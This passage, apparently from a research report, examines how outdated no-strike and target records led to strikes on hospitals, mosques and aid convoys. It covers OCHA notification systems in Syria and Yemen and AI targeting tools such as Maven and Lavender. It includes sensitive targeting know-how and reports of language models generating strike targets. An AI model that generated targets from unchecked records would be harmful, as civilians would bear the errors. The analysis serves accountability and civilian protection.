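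A US spokesman replied that the military had not targeted a mosque, and that the building it had targeted was about 50 feet from a mosque that was still standing. The Pentagon released a photograph of the undamaged mosque and described the target as a "partially constructed community center". In May, however, a US military investigation concluded that the target had been part of the mosque complex.

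The no-strike entry is secret, but these statements suggest that the planners knew of the older mosque and treated it as protected, while treating the new building next door as a separate site with no religious use. This would fit an entry whose outline covered only the older mosque. Such an entry could have been correct when an analyst drew it and become incomplete when construction of the new building began.

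The choice of weapons fits this reading too. The UN commission's investigators said the United States had tried to limit harm to the surroundings by hitting the building with ten bombs that produced little blast and fragmentation. A drone then fired two missiles at people running away. These bombs may have saved the older mosque, but they could not protect people inside the building that planners had targeted.

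In June 2017 Brigadier General Paul Bontrager, who led the military inquiry, announced that the strike had been legal and had caused one civilian casualty. His team had not visited the site or interviewed anyone on the ground. That makes the casualty figure hard to accept, since people in the village were most likely to know who had died.

Outside researchers had already gathered some of this missing evidence. Residents told Human Rights Watch, which published its findings in April, that no armed groups had been at the mosque and that all the victims were local civilians. Rescue workers told it that they had seen no weapons and that the dead and injured wore civilian clothes. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images and testimony, studied photographs of the building from before the strike. The group thought it an unlikely place for a secret meeting of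 al-Qaeda leaders because few of its rooms had doors between them and many residents came and went.

This evidence is stronger on the building's use than on who was inside. Residents of a rebel-held village might have reasons not to mention fighters, and a meeting could be held in a building without doors. But the military released no evidence of the meeting. Even if it happened, planners who knew the building was part of a mosque would have had to count the worshippers and consider whether the site had lost its protection. The UN commission found that the planners had known about the target for three days and had failed to take all feasible precautions, in violation of the law.

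### What an automatic alert could have caught

A simple alert program would compare the coordinates of a proposed target with the no-strike list and warn the user if they overlapped. At Kunduz such a program could have caught the error, but only if it checked the right coordinates. The ones that the ground controller supplied belonged to the intelligence compound, so a check on them would have found no overlap. The hospital's position was in the fire-control system, where an officer had put it about an hour before the attack. The alert would have had to

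- read the point at which the crew were actually aiming, and repeat the check whenever they changed it;
- run on the aircraft from a stored copy of the list, since the data link had failed;
- use the hospital's outline, or a small margin around it.

The margin matters because a warning for every protected site within 400 metres would also have gone off for the intended target. In a city, it would go off for almost any target, and crews would soon ignore it. A warning that the aimpoint was inside a hospital would be rare enough to take seriously, especially if the crew could not fire without a second person's approval.

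An alert at headquarters would have been less reliable. Because the data link was down, someone would have had to type in the coordinates the crew read out, and the officer who received them at 2.07 did not write them down.

After the attack, U.S. Central Command began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off. This addresses the failed email, but a stored copy includes only the sites listed when it was made. A copy from 2 October 2015 would have shown the trauma centre but not MSF's other three sites. The crew or a program must still compare the aimpoint with the copy.

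The same alert would probably have failed at al-Jinah. If the outline covered only the older mosque, the program could at most have warned that a protected site stood 15 metres from the target, which the planners already knew. To detect new construction, it would need the date when an analyst drew the outline and a recent image to compare with it. It would also need a rule that treats a new building beside a mosque as part of the mosque until someone shows otherwise. In a growing town this rule would produce many false warnings, because the building next to a mosque may well be a shop. An image could not show what the building was used for, so somebody would have to ask people who knew the village, and the planners had three days to do that.

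## Sharing hospital and aid-site coordinates with warring parties, 2014 to 2026

In 2015, MSF emailed the coordinates of its Kunduz hospital to US and Afghan offices. This was an example of humanitarian notification, in which aid organisations tell warring parties where they work and when they travel to avoid being attacked. Many aid workers still use the older term, deconfliction. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) has run notification systems in several places, including Syria, Yemen, Gaza and Ukraine. Such a system could have prevented the Belgrade error, because the information comes from the people inside the building, but it also gives the building's position to armies that may not intend to spare it.

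### What an organisation sends, and who checks it

An organisation fills in a form with the site's GPS coordinates and a description. OCHA forwards the details to an agreed contact in each military, usually by email or through a shared platform, and the military ideally acknowledges them. The Norwegian Refugee Council describes these steps in *Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)* and stresses that taking part is voluntary and does not change a site's legal protection.

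*Enhancing the security of civilians in conflict* (Gillard, 2024), a paper for the research institute Chatham House, reports that some states have refused to let aid organisations write to their armed forces directly, so the notices went through diplomats. MSF and the ICRC do not use the OCHA systems and deal with each warring party themselves. MSF also notifies armed groups. OCHA has mostly not done so, because only states have carried out large numbers of air strikes.

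For years OCHA did not check what it forwarded. In Syria it passed on the coordinates exactly as it received them. OCHA's *No Strike List Guidelines* for Yemen told organisations to have their own security officer and head of mission verify each location, and said that OCHA's team would not. In September 2019, after complaints about errors, OCHA introduced a longer procedure for Syria:

1. The organisation sends its form to a central email address.
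2. OCHA plots the coordinates on a map and sends the map back.
3. The organisation confirms that the point is in the right place.
4. OCHA gives the notice a reference number.
5. OCHA sends it to the militaries, or only to those the organisation has chosen.
6. OCHA asks each recipient to acknowledge it.
7. The recipients reply.

A mistyped digit or a point in the wrong village shows up on the map, but OCHA cannot use the map to check whether the building is still a clinic and has to trust that it is.

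An acknowledgement means only that somebody received the message. The military may not have added the site to its own no-strike list, and may not agree that the building is a hospital. For convoys, though, acknowledgement has often come to serve as permission. UN security rules in some countries require a reply before staff may travel, so a military can stop a convoy by not replying. Chatham House advises against any rule that makes movement depend on a reply.

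A notice about a warehouse may be good for years, but a notice about a convoy is useful for a few hours and must reach whoever is watching the road. The US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria accepted notices of fixed sites from September 2014 and notices of movements only later, according to OCHA's *Deconfliction of movements in Iraq*. NRC recommends giving 24 hours' notice of a movement. In Syria, OCHA asked for 72 hours' notice, with the route, timetable, purpose and ideally the number and type of vehicles. A longer notice period gives planners more time but makes it more likely that a driver will fall ill or a road will close after the notice has gone out.

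Taking a site off the list is harder than adding it. If an armed group seizes a listed warehouse and fills it with weapons, an aid organisation that withdraws the entry alerts the other side to the change, in effect giving it military intelligence. If the organisation keeps the entry, it appears to be shielding an arms store. Organisations can clean up the whole list at regular intervals without giving reasons, so that no single removal stands out. But they are slow to remove sites they have left, and Chatham House reports that senior UN officials resist removals because they fear blame if a removed site is then bombed. Keeping an abandoned clinic on the list endangers nobody directly, but a military that finds the building empty has a reason to doubt the other entries.

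### Syria: a small list with wrong coordinates

OCHA set up the Syrian system in 2014, when the US-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State group there, and added Russia and Turkey as recipients after they intervened. It did not give the coordinates to the Syrian government, whose air force was responsible for many of the attacks on hospitals, but expected Russia to pass them on.

The list was short, with 778 sites by late 2018, according to a figure cited by The Century Foundation. Sixty clinics in rebel-held areas had joined that April. The twelve organisations running them said openly that they did not trust Russia or Syria to obey the law. But they hoped listing the clinics would deter attacks, because OCHA had assured them it would monitor and report any attacks that occurred.

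A year later, Syrian and Russian forces began an offensive against Idlib, the last large rebel-held region. In the offensive's first month, the UN recorded 25 attacks on 22 medical facilities. The *New York Times* later assembled a partial list of 182 notified sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them, all hospitals or clinics, since April. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria* republished that investigation, which also examined the list's quality.

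At least three relief groups had submitted wrong coordinates. The listed positions were off by about 240 metres for one health centre and about 765 metres for one hospital. When reporters asked the hospital's supporters about the error, a staff member checked all their entries and found that 14 of 19 were wrong. A pharmacist had recorded the original locations. OCHA had held the list for eight months without questioning it.

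Russia emphasized such errors. Its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said in September 2019 that some entries were up to ten kilometres out, that Russia had received 12 false coordinates in July alone, and that one listed hospital was an arms depot. The *New York Times* showed that some of his claims were false. The confirmed errors still mattered, because a force that relied on a point 765 metres from a hospital could have protected the wrong building and bombed the hospital in good faith.

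### Did the attackers aim with the list?

Many Syrian doctors came to believe that the list was being used to bomb the sites on it. Health workers called it a "target menu", according to Middle East Eye's *Russia reportedly bombed four Syrian hospitals in 12 hours*. In May 2019 Mark Lowcock, then head of OCHA, asked the Security Council why an organisation would hand over a hospital's location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital".

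It is well established that aircraft bombed listed hospitals and that Russia had the coordinates of many of them. There is also strong evidence that Russian pilots bombed four of the listed hospitals. The *New York Times* compared plane spotters' logs with recordings of Russian air force radio from 5 and 6 May 2019. According to the logs, Russian pilots were above each hospital when the bombs fell, and on the recordings the pilots confirmed each release, as The Moscow Times (2019) reported.

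Nobody has shown publicly that a planner took a hospital's position from the list, and the case for it is circumstantial. Lowcock observed that many listed sites other than hospitals had escaped attack, but an attacker who wanted to destroy hospitals would have spared those sites whether or not he used the list. Munzer al-Khalil, who ran the health directorate in Idlib, said that the bombing became more frequent and more precise after hospitals shared their coordinates. He was well placed to notice, though better weapons or more surveillance could have had the same effect. Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* reports that a doctor in Aleppo refused to give the UN his hospital's location in 2016 and later credited this for its survival. This is weak evidence, since other hospitals that did not share their locations were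 bombed.

The strongest evidence that attackers did not depend on shared coordinates is that hospitals in Syria were being bombed long before many of them joined the UN's list. Physicians for Human Rights corroborated 566 attacks on 348 medical facilities between 2011 and May 2019. Of about 120 attacks in 2018, only a handful reportedly struck listed sites. Fadi al-Dairi, whose organisation supported 53 listed sites, assumed that Russia and Syria could find hospitals without the UN's help.

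Aircraft bombed the hospital whose listed coordinates were off by 765 metres and the health centre whose coordinates were off by 240 metres. A crew that aimed at the listed points would have hit something else, so the attackers must have had another source or used the list only as a starting point and then searched the area from the air. Such a search is plausible at 240 metres but less so at 765.

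The list probably did little to help attackers find well-known hospitals, but the danger was greater for hidden ones. By 2018, many hospitals in rebel-held areas had moved into basements and caves, and their managers had stopped displaying the red crescent for fear of attack. Sharing these hospitals' coordinates revealed locations that their staff had tried to conceal.

### The UN Board of Inquiry

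On 30 July 2019, ten governments complained to UN Secretary-General António Guterres that nobody had investigated the attacks. Two days later he announced a Board of Inquiry, led by Chikadibia Obiakor, a retired Nigerian general. The Board began with seven incidents but dropped one because the hospital involved did not meet its terms of reference. Its 185-page report is confidential, but Guterres published a summary on 6 April 2020. *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, Hamza's teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints much of the summary, and an Associated Press report carried by The Garden Island covers the remaining incidents.

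| Site and date of attack in 2019 | Where OCHA had sent the coordinates | Who the Board thought responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary school, Madiq Castle, 28 April | Nowhere; the school was not listed | Government or its allies, "highly probable" |
| Health centre, Rakaya, 3 May | Russia, January 2019 | Government, "highly probable" |
| Health centre, Kafr Nabutha, 7 May | Russia, March 2018 | Government and its allies, "plausible" |
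| Nayrab refugee camp, Aleppo, 14 May | US-led coalition and Turkey, April 2018 | Armed opposition groups or the militant group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, "probable" |
| Surgical hospital, Kafr Nobol, 4 July | Russia, February 2018 | Government or its allies, "highly probable" |
| Child protection centre, Ariha, 28 July | Russia, September 2018 | Government or its allies, "highly probable" |

The Board found that OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for the sites at Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha, so wrong coordinates cannot explain those attacks. It found nothing to support the Syrian government's claim that armed groups had taken over every health facility in Idlib. The Board could not tell whether Russia had passed the coordinates to the Syrian government, so the government may have bombed the listed clinic at Rakaya without having received the list. The bomb at Rakaya landed about 15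 metres from the building and the one at Ariha two or three metres away, so it is unclear whether the crews were aiming at the buildings or at something nearby.

The camp at Nayrab, where eleven people died, was the only site in the table whose attackers were probably rebels, and the system had no way to notify them. OCHA had also registered the whole camp, even though a pro-government militia had a strong presence inside it. The Board recommended listing only specific installations, since any army would find it difficult to respect a protected area that contains both fighters and schools.

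Guterres stressed that the inquiry, which had a narrow mandate, was not a court and made no legal findings. Syria did not answer requests for visas, so the Board never saw the sites. Critics objected most to the phrase "and/or its allies". The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *How a UN Board of Inquiry Failed to Address the Real Problem* (2020) criticized the summary for never naming Russia and the Board for not examining earlier Russian strikes on the Kafr Nobol hospital. The Board was right to be careful about incidents at sites it could not visit, but choosing six incidents out of dozens left out some with the best evidence.

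Its advice on the system was to notify every party directly, including the Syrian government, unless an organisation asked OCHA not to for security reasons. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre replied that this would give the suspected attacker more targeting information. The merit of the advice depends on whether the Syrian air force was bombing hospitals by mistake, and the evidence gives little reason to think it was.

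Russia left the system on 23 June 2020. According to TASS, Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council that terrorists had used some of the listed sites, and he thought the UN should give its information to the Syrian authorities instead. The Jakarta Post's *Russia quits UN system aimed at protecting hospitals, aid in Syria* (2020) quoted him as saying that the withdrawal did not threaten aid workers. In practice, the withdrawal ended the only channel through which OCHA expected to reach the Syrian air force.

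### Yemen: a very long list

In Yemen, OCHA shared coordinates with the Saudi-led coalition, which began its air campaign against the Houthi movement in 2015. From Sunday to Wednesday, organisations could ask OCHA to add or remove a fixed site, and OCHA sent the week's requests to the coalition on Thursday morning. The coalition might therefore not learn of a clinic that opened on a Thursday afternoon until a week later.

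The list grew to tens of thousands of sites. The Century Foundation cites 64,000 for late 2018, while Chatham House gave more than 28,000 in 2024. The totals may differ because the list was cleaned up or the sites were counted differently. Besides hospitals and aid offices, the later total included cement factories and World Heritage sites. OCHA sometimes also sent temporary notices for any restaurant or supermarket that UN staff visited.

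Gillard doubts that any military can make proper use of tens of thousands of entries. The number of entries is the lesser problem, because a computer can compare a target with 28,000 points in an instant. The greater problems are that aid organisations cannot vouch for a privately owned cement factory, and that almost every target in a city full of listed restaurants would set off a warning. Some militaries also liked a long list because it made their targeting look rigorous, whether or not they used it.

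Lowcock said in October 2018 that the system had been "largely effective" in sparing the aid operation from accidental harm. His statement carries weight because he was so doubtful about the Syrian system a few months later, but it covers only aid operations. In August 2018, a UN panel of experts found that the coalition had failed to abide by its no-strike list, according to ADHRB's *A review of the Group of Eminent Experts’ report on Human Rights* (2018).

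Sharing a hospital's coordinates with the Saudi-led coalition did not always prevent a strike. On 15 August 2016, an air strike on the hospital in the town of Abs killed 19 people and injured 24. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) had shared the hospital's location with the coalition at least every three months for a year, most recently five days before the strike, according to MSF's *Saudi-Led Airstrike on Abs Hospital Cannot be Justified as Unintentional Error*. The coalition's investigators described the strike as an attack on a car. If so, the crew were following a moving target and needed to know what it was passing. Checking planned targets against a list of protected sites would not have told them.

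On 11 June 2018 the coalition bombed a new MSF cholera centre in Abs, before it had any patients. The investigators accepted part of the blame but said that MSF had displayed no distinctive emblem and had never explicitly asked for a place on the no-strike list. MSF's *Unacceptable investigation findings into Abs health centre bombing* responds that the compound had three logos and that MSF had sent its location to the right coalition authorities in writing at least 12 times. The Real News Network's *Saudi Arabia Tried to Blame Doctors Without Borders for Bombing* reports that the coalition had acknowledged this in writing at least nine times. Both accounts could be true if one office was answering the letters and another was waiting for a particular form. In either case, the law does not require an aid organisation to ask for protection.

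The coalition made the same argument more bluntly in 2022, after it struck a detention facility. Its officials said that neither OCHA nor the ICRC had notified them of the site. This reversed the list's purpose by treating any site missing from it as open to attack. NRC therefore advises aid workers to say "permanently notified sites" rather than "no-strike list".

Air strikes resumed on a larger scale in July 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Strikes Endangering Civilians in Yemen and Saudi Arabia* (2026) found that Yemeni government forces, acting with the coalition, had hit the only working runway at Sanaa airport three times to stop an Iranian airline's flight from landing. Notice of an aid flight could protect that aircraft from strikes, but it would not keep the runway usable for later flights.

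### Gaza and the World Central Kitchen convoy

OCHA's list for Gaza is much narrower, and a short list of well-known places should be easier to respect. The list covers places that a humanitarian organisation runs and believes are used only for aid. OCHA removes temporary sites, such as food distribution points, when the work there ends.

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones destroyed three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, and killed seven of its workers. The workers had just escorted aid trucks to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah. The Israeli military had authorised the convoy. According to DFAT (2024), an Australian special adviser's report on the strike, the charity said that its cars carried its logo on their roofs and that its movements "were known by everybody at the IDF".

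The military published the results of its own inquiry four days later. According to its statement, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), a drone crew had seen a gunman on one of the trucks, and a commander "mistakenly assumed" that gunmen were also in the accompanying cars. Israel Hayom's *IDF dismisses 2 officers over deadly drone strikes on aid workers* (2024) reported that officers had failed to read messages saying the aid workers would leave the warehouse in cars. Attempts to reach the charity failed. The inquiry also found that the drone's camera could not make out the logos in the dark. The gunship crew at Kunduz had similarly failed to recognise the flags on the hospital roof.

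The notice was therefore accurate and had arrived, but it did not reach the people who fired. The strike would have broken the military's own rules even without the notice. Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza* described the strike as unauthorised and noted that the cars posed no immediate risk to troops. The military dismissed a major and a reserve colonel and reprimanded more senior officers. World Central Kitchen called the strike a direct attack and asked for an independent international investigation. The Australian adviser, retired air force chief Mark Binskin, concluded that the military had not knowingly or deliberately targeted the charity. His account and the Israeli one both depend largely on evidence that the military supplied.

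In May 2024 Human Rights Watch described eight Israeli strikes on aid convoys and premises whose coordinates aid groups had given to the Israeli authorities. One, in January, hit a compound housing staff of the International Rescue Committee and Medical Aid for Palestinians. Medical Aid for Palestinians said Israel had given British officials six different explanations for the strike. In March 2025 tank fire killed a UN worker in a guesthouse in Deir al-Balah whose location the UN had reported to Israel. The Israeli military at first denied striking the building. A month later it said its troops had not identified the building as a UN facility and had fired because they believed enemy fighters were there.

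If these replies are truthful, the Israeli military had a continuing problem getting notices to its units, which it could have fixed by giving them the list. The alternative is that some units had the list and disregarded it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is correct without seeing what was on the screen of the person who fired.

### Convoys in Ukraine and Sudan

OCHA has run a notification system in Ukraine since 2015, covering fixed sites and movements by land and water, according to its *Civil-Military Coordination & Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)*. The system continued after the full-scale invasion of 2022, even though its recipients included the Russian military, which had left the Syrian system in 2020.

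In Sudan, an attack in June 2025 killed five people in a convoy of 15 trucks carrying food and other supplies towards El Fasher. The World Food Programme and UNICEF said they had shared the route in advance and that the parties knew where the trucks were. The army and the opposing Rapid Support Forces blamed each other. Because the agencies had notified both sides, the notice could not help identify the attacker, though it might have in a war where only one side had aircraft.

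### Whether to share at all

Aid organisations disagree about what they gain by sharing coordinates. For some, the main benefit is evidence that an attacker knew what it was bombing. Defense One's *Why Is Russia Undermining International Efforts in Syria?* (2020) argued that this had become the Syrian system's primary use, and al-Dairi and others hoped that their lists would serve in war-crimes trials decades later. Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, thought that listing could also deter attacks, but only if a reliable and well-publicised investigation followed each one. Syria had no such investigations, partly because Russia could veto action in the Security Council.

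Critics also object to sharing coordinates for reasons other than the fear of targeting. The Norwegian Refugee Council warns that a notification system can create a false sense of security and shift the work of identifying protected places from armies to aid workers. Humanitarian Outcomes (2022), a research group that tracks attacks on aid workers, judged that such notification, known as deconfliction, had a poor track record. In *Deconfliction*, written for the research unit of Médecins Sans Frontières, Neuman (2025) sees a risk that such limited arrangements will replace legal guarantees.

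As a compromise, MSF gives coordinates directly to the warring parties and, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Deconfliction*, tries to share only those of places it is responsible for. A military that thinks a hospital has lost its protection then knows whom to call, and MSF has a chance to argue before anyone fires. A small Syrian charity lacks the staff and standing to do this, and the practice did not prevent the attacks on the hospitals in Kunduz and Abs.

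Whether to share a hospital's coordinates should depend mainly on who will receive them. If a military wants to avoid hospitals but knows little about the area, withholding the coordinates would be reckless. If it is already bombing hospitals on purpose, a well-known hospital loses little by being listed and may gain evidence for a later trial, but a hidden one could lose its secrecy, the only protection that works. In Syria, staff at hospitals facing such attacks were often not free to make this choice. Al-Khalil said many donors refused to support a medical facility unless it joined the UN system, and "we did not have much of an option". The UN called the system voluntary, and could have made it so by asking donors to drop that condition.

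## How AI decision support changes the effect of a bad record, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, software has taken over more of the work of finding and ranking targets and preparing strikes. The best-documented examples are the US military's Maven Smart System and two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender. Such software can turn an outdated database entry into a strike more quickly, but it could also find outdated entries that analysts have no time to look for.

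### Maven, from drone footage to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. The project trained computer-vision software to pick out people, vehicles and possible militant hideouts. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the software company Palantir took its place, as Shabibi recounted in *Maven's dawn* (2026). Shabibi draws on a book about the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, who says US forces were using Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017.

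The early versions often failed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's reporting that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. According to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, later versions also had trouble with snow, dense foliage and decoys, and their accuracy could still fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape.

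The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, handles much more than video. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it takes in radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data. From these it produces

- a single map of enemy and friendly positions;
- lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance;
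- a suggestion of which unit should attack, with what weapon and from what direction;
- new target lists after a strike, based on reports of the damage.

Since late 2024 the system has also included large language models, starting with Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and brought in OpenAI and other companies. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that US forces attacked in Iran within 96 hours.

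Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders can identify a target, choose among the proposed ways to attack it and act on the choice in one system. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike, but it is less clear how much of each target's file they read.

By 2026 every US military service and combatant command could use Maven. The deputy defense secretary wrote that year that it would become a "program of record", which secures its place in the military's long-term plans. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

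Drone video shows a building as it is now, but the record of what the building is used for usually comes from a database such as MIDB and may be years old. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that once such records enter Maven, the software preserves their errors and moves them into operations faster. Better cameras or more accurate computer vision would not address their concern unless someone used them to check the records.

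A correct detection can also lead to a mistaken strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the people who acted on Maven's correct detection were wrong about who was in the vehicle.

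### Gospel, Lavender and counting people by phone

Israel's Gospel system looks for buildings, tunnels and other structures to target, using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance of people's movements. Lavender is a database that gives each person in it a score for how likely they are to be a threat, based on phone records, social-media connections and frequent changes of address (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence staff.

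Airwars cites reports that Lavender at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets for apparent links to Hamas. One intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human" apart from giving approval. The Israeli military says that a person must always approve an attack, and it has compared the software to an Excel sheet. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The source's account could still be true. If so, the short checks would have been a human policy that commanders could have changed without altering the software.

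A third reported tool estimated how many civilians were near a target. According to press investigations in 2024, including one by the *New York Times*, the Israeli military often used phone activity across a neighbourhood to estimate what share of residents had left, then applied that share to individual buildings. If half the phones had gone, a house where ten people used to live would be counted as holding five. The military has said that its procedures require it to assess expected civilian harm individually for each target.

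Even an accurate neighbourhood average can be badly wrong for one building. People who flee their homes often gather in schools and hospitals, which may fill up while the surrounding streets empty. Phones also run out of power in a siege, so estimates based on phone data can miss people. A neighbourhood average resembles a stale record because it describes how people used to be spread among the buildings.

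### How the software can make a bad record worse

**More targets per day**

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the share of wrong records stays the same, striking ten times as many targets means relying on ten times as many wrong records. The share may also rise, because a staff working faster soon runs out of the targets it knows best and turns to records that nobody has studied closely. The former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst whom Woodcock and Dorsey cite alleged that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran.

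Attacking faster does not add errors from bad records if an army would have attacked the same places anyway, but it leaves less time to learn from the first mistake. After the bombing of the Amiriyah shelter in 1991, General Schwarzkopf began personally reviewing proposed Baghdad targets. At a rate of 5,000 targets in 96 hours, an army could carry out thousands more strikes before anyone established what the first bomb hit.

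AI decision support can leave less time to check each target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used a 20-person team with Maven to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 people. If those 20 people had to check 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a summary and glance at a picture, but far too little to find someone who knows the town. No source reports that the team worked at that pace, and many of the decisions would be to leave a place alone.

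**Lost dates and sources.** Suppose that Maven displays the railway shed from the earlier example, still listed as a repair depot and last checked in 2018, beside a radar contact from this morning. If the program shows the date it imported the entry instead of the date of the last check, the entry will look new. A language model asked for a summary may leave out the date and call the building a repair depot in the same confident prose it uses for everything else. Both problems depend on how the software is designed. A program can keep a date and a source with every fact it displays, and can do so more reliably than an officer copying notes into a folder.

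**False agreement.** An officer who looks up the shed may find a database entry, a map label, a written summary, a high priority score and a recommended weapon, all consistent with a repair depot. If the other four derive from the database entry, all five are no better than one source. The same problem misled the reviewers in the Belgrade case, but software can produce such copies much faster. It can also hide the connection, for instance if developers used the database to label the images that trained a computer-vision program to recognize depots. The program's classification of the shed would then seem to come from the image but would partly repeat the database.

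Wood and colleagues warn that the way software presents a recommendation can lead people to take it for granted, even when they make the whole decision themselves. Good performance can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen two hundred correct recommendations has little reason to suspect that the next one relies on an outdated record, because that record looks the same as a correct one.

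### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. The real age of US target records is secret, and nobody has published how often such sites change use.

Suppose that 1% of the sites in a target database change use each year, that the changes occur at a steady rate, and that nobody updates the entries. After *t* years, the share of wrong records is 1 − e^(−0.01*t*). That gives 1.0% after one year, 4.9% after five and 6.8% after seven. To keep the example simple, assume that every site that changes use becomes civilian and that the army picks its targets at random from the database. Then

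expected wrongful strikes = number of targets × share of wrong records × chance that the checks miss the error.

Suppose two officers check each target, all the records are seven years old, and an officer with enough time misses 20% of the wrong ones. If the officers use independent sources, both will miss an error in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the second officer relies on the first officer's findings, the figure stays at 20%. Haste might raise each officer's miss rate from 20% to 40%.

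| Targets | How the two officers check | Chance that both miss an error | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Enough time, independent sources | 4% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | Enough time, independent sources | 4% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | In haste, independent sources | 16% | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | Enough time, second repeats first | 20% | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | In haste, second repeats first | 40% | 27.0 |
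| 1,000 | Both only reread the database entry | 100% | 67.6 |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of targets rises tenfold, but the expected number of wrongful strikes rises a hundredfold because the checks are also weaker. In this example, dependence between the checks increases wrongful strikes slightly more than haste does. The last row shows the extreme case, in which the officers take care but check only the entry itself.

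Newer records would reduce the expected number of wrongful strikes in every row. If the records were one year old instead of seven, the number in the fifth row would fall from 27 to 4, even with hasty and dependent checks.

The model leaves out several factors. Sites change use at an uneven rate, and a war may speed up the changes by driving people out of some buildings and into others. Commanders do not choose targets at random, and may know the most important ones well. A few bad strikes can kill more people than many others combined, so the expected number of strikes is a poor guide to the number of deaths.

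### Using the same software to find bad records

The best argument for such software is that it can do the tedious checking that people cannot keep up with. Analysts who updated MIDB by hand fell behind their own schedule. The software's speed makes a bad record dangerous, but it would also help to find bad records, because a program could compare every entry each week with the latest satellite image, commercial maps and lists from aid organisations.

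Existing products come close to this. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, another Palantir system, which uses computer vision to track objects and changes in structures and terrain. Palantir says users can set rules that trigger automatic notices. Such a rule could flag any building listed as a barracks where recent images show a playground. According to Bot Mutiny, a Palantir spokesperson who was asked about civilian deaths said that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". This is the company's description of its own product, and there is little public evidence of how well Maven finds outdated records.

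Even a mediocre program could be useful. Suppose it checks 10,000 seven-year-old records, of which 676 are wrong at the rate above, and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag about 541 wrong records and 466 correct ones. If each flag takes an hour to investigate, 25 analysts could investigate them all in a working week, whereas investigating every record would take them ten weeks. Only about 1.5% of the unflagged records would be wrong. If the army held back every flagged target until an analyst had resolved the flag, the 27 expected wrongful strikes in the table's fifth row would fall to about six.

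These rates are also invented, and the real ones would vary widely from place to place. Maven's poor results in some terrain suggest caution. Images also often cannot show what happens indoors, as with the new building at al-Jinah. If the program missed most schools in converted buildings, an unflagged record might seem safer to use than it was.

Building such a check depends on priorities as much as on technology. Devitt (2022) argues that well-designed teams of people and AI could make it easier to comply with the law and protect civilians. But if software engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected objects, their programs will be better at finding things to attack than at recognising protected objects.

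People can also cause harm by ignoring software that is correct. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress. Similarly, a warning that a target looks like a school won't protect the people inside if officers are used to dismissing such warnings.

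### Experiments on automation bias

How often officers would accept a wrong recommendation remains uncertain. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results, from two simulated drone-warfare experiments, one with 135 people in person and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight images in a row, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

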